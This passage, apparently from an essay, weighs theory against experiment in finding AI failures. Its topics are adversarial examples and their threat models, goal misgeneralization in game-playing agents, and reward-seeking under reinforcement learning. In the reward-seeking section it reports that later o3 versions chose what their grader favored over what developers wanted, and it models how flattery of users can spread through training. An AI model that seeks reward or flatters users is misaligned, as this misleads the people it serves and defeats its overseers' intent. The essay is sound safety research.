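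The order of events supports him less. Dekel and Shamir's precise definition had little influence on neural network research, and robust error became a central concept only after an experiment showed researchers what to define. Critics of agent foundations research ask how anyone can tell, without such experiments, that a new concept is the right one. They also complain that its supporters have been vague about how a better understanding of agency would make AI systems safer.

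Soares conceded that the evidence for MIRI's progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work. He replied that formal concepts can take a long time to emerge from good intuitions. His example was Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, guided by an intuition he could not formalize, before James Clerk Maxwell expressed it in a few equations that others could use. The example also supports the critics, since Faraday's notes recorded experiments.

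In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares feared that some of them might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and found that researchers thought more freely when they did not expect to publish. He listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks. That loss is especially serious for a theory meant to predict failures, because outsiders cannot check an unpublished prediction against what happens.

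MIRI's new projects involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, so Soares was not rejecting experiments. But he set aside work on making current systems more robust, because he expected an advanced system built on similar principles to remain too opaque to align, however robust it was.

Others look for better concepts while staying closer to current models. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) agrees that good science often needs the right concepts first, and suspects that the usual ways of describing language models hold research back. He proposes describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence during training. He judges such concepts by whether they help people understand, predict and align models, which experiments can at least partly settle.

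### A narrow definition of the threat

Researchers can also define a problem precisely and still choose the wrong one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that this had happened in research on defences. Well over fifty papers had used the same rules, which allow the attacker only a small change to a randomly chosen input. Many of these papers were presented as contributions to security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change.

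Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border to get it past a program that recognizes copyrighted video, because the viewers want to watch the match and won't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Many papers imagined an attacker who puts a barely visible pattern on a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but it would be easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

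An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the classifier's error on ordinary inputs.

They also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had broken it under the usual rules. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels around it alone, reduced its accuracy to zero. In another, they drew a randomly placed line across the image and needed a median of six attempts to find an error, though people could still read the digits.

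Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with his coauthors about the test set attack. They thought a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. He replied that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and repeat. The fast gradient sign method produces a single altered image for each input. That image takes up no volume, yet an undefended network nearly always misclassifies it. He recommended weighing standard error against robust error according to how often one expects an attacker. In one comparison, a robust network was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

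Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that solving this toy problem would help with harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training directly against the chosen kind of change and did not seem to protect against other kinds. Small changes may matter more to security now that people ask AI models about pictures they are also looking at themselves. The images that Nie and colleagues used against commercial models in 2026 are closer to a realistic threat than a pattern on a stop sign. An attacker in that situation still benefits from subtle changes but has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

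The theorems on robust learning are more general than the research on defences. Montasser's 2026 result holds for any perturbation set, including the set of all pictures in which a person would recognize the same object. But nobody knows how to write that set down, so engineers can't train against it. As a practical substitute, Gilmer and colleagues suggest holding back some kinds of alteration during training and using them for testing.

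### Learned goals

In at least one case, an argument came before the experiment. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, one that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective. Programmers choose the training objective, but not the network's own. Training favours any objective that leads to good results on the training examples, and several objectives may do so equally well.

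In their example, a program learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second program would still navigate skilfully, but it would go to a red object instead of the intended door.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of such failures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained programs to play simple video games, then changed the games and observed what the programs did.

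| What the program learned to do | What changed in the test | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Reach a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89 percent of the time |
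| Open chests with keys, where chests outnumber keys | Keys outnumber chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The cheese maze implements an idea that Hubinger published in 2020, and the game with keys comes from a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The experimenters therefore knew from the argument where to look. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the coin experiment with the same result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, while a baseline program got it in 55.5 percent. Even that small difference may have come from the trained program being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

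Hubinger and colleagues did not say whether a program would follow colour or shape, or how much variety in training would prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the program kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

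The experiments also tested a broader claim than the original one. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, they noted, but doesn't search for ways to do so. Langosco and colleagues instead defined the failure by behaviour. Let $\tau$ be the record of what a program does in the test. They compare two explanations of it:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

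Here $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is the probability of the record if the program pursues some goal $R$, and $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ is its probability if the program follows some fixed rule $d$ without a goal. The weights $\eta$ describe how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. The program's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the test and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is larger on average than $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. A program can meet this definition without carrying out any internal search, so the games do not show that training produced optimizers. They also do not test for deceptive alignment.

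The argument also drew on failures that researchers had already observed. Hubinger and colleagues knew about adversarial examples and the difficulty of inferring a goal from behaviour. They used evolution as an analogy, because natural selection favours having many descendants but people often choose to have none. They did not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Langosco and colleagues built games in which the failure was likely, so their results show that it can happen, but not how often it happens in settings that weren't designed to produce it.

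Even with these qualifications, the prediction succeeded. Hubinger and colleagues described a failure before anyone had built an experiment for it, and they did so without a theorem or a mature theory.

### Reward-seeking

Research on reward-seeking has alternated between argument and measurement. The idea goes back at least to essays by Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023, both cited in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026). A toy model that followed these essays, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely.

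To see why variety might matter, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind gets 1,000 episodes of practice if there are ten kinds, but only ten episodes if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 10,000 episodes either way. Greater variety therefore gives this general strategy an advantage, even if it was rare at the start. In *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make up for a lower starting probability.

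In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. In December, vigji reported that a similar test did not show this effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

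Also in December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues presented a general theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want it to replace some of the qualitative argument that dominates the subject, and they tested it on several training methods and models. It leads to the same prediction as the toy model: for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

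A related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. The simplest version assumes that training raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward $w$. Let $z$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the share of answers that have it. One round of training then changes this share by

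$$\Delta q=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average reward. Suppose 20 percent of answers flatter the user, and that these earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is $0.2\times0.8\times0.1=0.016$ and the average reward is 0.52, so the share of flattering answers rises by 3.1 percentage points. Nobody has to reward flattery for this to happen. It is enough that flattering answers tend to be better in some other way.

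*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests this on a small artificial policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait became more common if it was correlated with high quality and rarer if it was correlated with low quality, and the equation closely matched these changes. If no action had the trait, its share could not change.

This last result also shows a limit on what such equations can predict. In the simple version, $q=0$ makes the covariance zero, so the equation cannot predict when a completely new trait will appear. It also applies only to traits that someone has thought to define and measure. If a researcher measures the covariance during training and then calculates the change, the equation explains the change but does not forecast it, because a forecast would need the covariance in advance.

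Højmark and colleagues' measurements come from one training run, so they don't test the effect of variety. The result for Olmo 3 might mean that its training was too short or too uniform to favour reward-seeking, or that the effect is specific to certain models. A theorist could fit either explanation to the result afterwards. It would be more convincing to calculate from a model's training tasks how much reward-seeking to expect, and publish that prediction before measuring the actual amount.

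Even so, people described reward-seeking years before anyone measured it in this way, whereas no one had described adversarial examples in networks before the experiment.

### How much can one case show?

The case of adversarial examples shows that a large body of correct theorems about a system can leave a basic failure undiscovered. It does not show that theory never reveals such failures, and the example of learned goals is evidence that argument sometimes does.

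These two cases are weak evidence of how often theory foresees basic failures. If we start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after one miss, adversarial examples, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is between 1 and 84 percent. Counting learned goals as a success changes the range to between 9 and 91 percent.

Even these wide ranges are valid only if the cases are a fair sample, and they are not. People discuss adversarial examples because the failure was surprising. A failure that theorists foresaw and engineers prevented would attract less attention, and we can't count the failures that nobody has found through theory or testing. A list of predictions made before the relevant experiments, including the ones that turned out wrong, would be better evidence.

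Learning theorists wanted to explain why trained programs succeed on new examples, and few looked for ways to make those programs fail. Hubinger, Soares and van der Weij did look for failures, which should make them more likely to find some but also to describe failures that never occur. Learning theorists could at least prove their theorems, whereas much of the work on advanced AI still depends on concepts without agreed definitions.
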